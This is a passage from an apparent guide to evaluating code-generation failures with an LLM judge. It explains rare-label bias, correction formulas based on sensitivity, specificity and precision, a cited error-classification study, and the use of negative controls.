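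The task was easier than labelling single replies because the judge had a second reply for comparison and could declare a tie. But the verdicts are less informative, since two irrelevant replies would also tie, and so a verdict doesn't show whether either reply is about the question. The criterion also covered repetition and unnecessary filler, which a relevant answer can contain. Huang and colleagues give the raw percentage agreement without a kappa. If most of the pairs were ties, two people who declared a tie nearly every time would agree about as often.

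### When one label is rare

Unrelated output is probably rare in strong models, and rarity makes a good judge look better than it is. Suppose 5% of a model's failures are truly unrelated to their programs. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90, which means that it labels 90% of the unrelated replies as unrelated. Its specificity is 0.95, which means that it gives some other label to 95% of the replies that are related. For 2,000 failures, the result is:

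| | Judge: unrelated | Judge: other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unrelated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly related | 95 | 1,805 | 1,900 |
| Total | 185 | 1,815 | 2,000 |

Of the 185 replies that the judge labels as unrelated, 95 (about half) are mislabeled, even though the judge is correct on 94.75% of all replies. A judge that never used the label would be correct on 95% of them. Kappa, at only 0.61, reflects this problem somewhat better than accuracy does. If the same judge were used on a model whose failures are 40% unrelated, perhaps because its input was damaged, only about 8% of the "unrelated" labels would be false.

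An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct the total. Let p be the true share of unrelated replies and q the share that the judge reports. The judge's count consists of the unrelated replies it catches and the related ones it mislabels:

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

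If the judge above labels 12% of the failures as unrelated, the corrected share is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8%. The correction applies only to the total and doesn't show which labels are false.

The formula also can't correct for a judge whose verdicts carry no information. The trading judge rejected none of the silent failures, so its sensitivity to them was 0, and it accepted every good program, so its specificity was 1. The denominator is then 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, which leaves the formula undefined.

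A similar correction appears in *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), which used GPT-4.1-mini to classify the causes of 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in generated code, after checking it on 600 errors that two experts had labelled. The model's labels matched the experts' exactly for 81% to 91% of the errors, depending on the language and the kind of error. It labelled common causes well but was less reliable on rare ones. For compilation errors, it identified only about half of the 25 cases the experts had labelled "other". When a program crashed with little information, it tended to label the cause as an invalid memory position, so that category was overcounted and others were undercounted.

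To see how much the judge's errors mattered, Nogueira and colleagues multiplied each count by the judge's precision (the share of its labels that are right) and divided by its recall (another name for sensitivity). None of their overall trends changed. In the table above, the precision is 90/185 and the recall is 0.90, so the corrected count is 185 × (90/185) / 0.90 = 100, which matches the true count.

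This method needs a gold set in which each label is about as common as in the full data, because precision rises when a label is more common. Their gold set was a random sample within each language. If half of it were unrelated output, the same judge would have a precision of about 0.95, and the corrected count would be 195 instead of 100. The formula with specificity doesn't have this problem, so it suits a gold set with extra examples of a rare failure.

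Both methods are only as accurate as their inputs. Suppose the evaluator estimates the specificity of 0.95 from 100 related replies, five of which the judge mislabelled. The true specificity could easily be between 0.89 and 0.98. For an observed share of 12%, the corrected share would then range from about 1% to about 11%, which is too wide to be of much use. If the observed share is below the rate at which the judge labels related replies as unrelated, the formula gives a negative number, which means that the data are consistent with no unrelated output.

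When a label is rare, it is often simpler to read the replies that carry it. In the example, a person would read 185 replies instead of 2,000 and could discard the 95 false labels. The ten unrelated replies that the judge missed are harder to find because they are scattered among the other 1,815, and a random sample of 200 of those would contain about one.

Negative controls are the practical way to estimate how many unrelated outputs the judge misses, provided there are enough controls and they resemble the model's real unrelated output. Seven correct rejections in a row support a sensitivity of at least 59%. Supporting at least 90% with the same confidence would take about 35 in a row.
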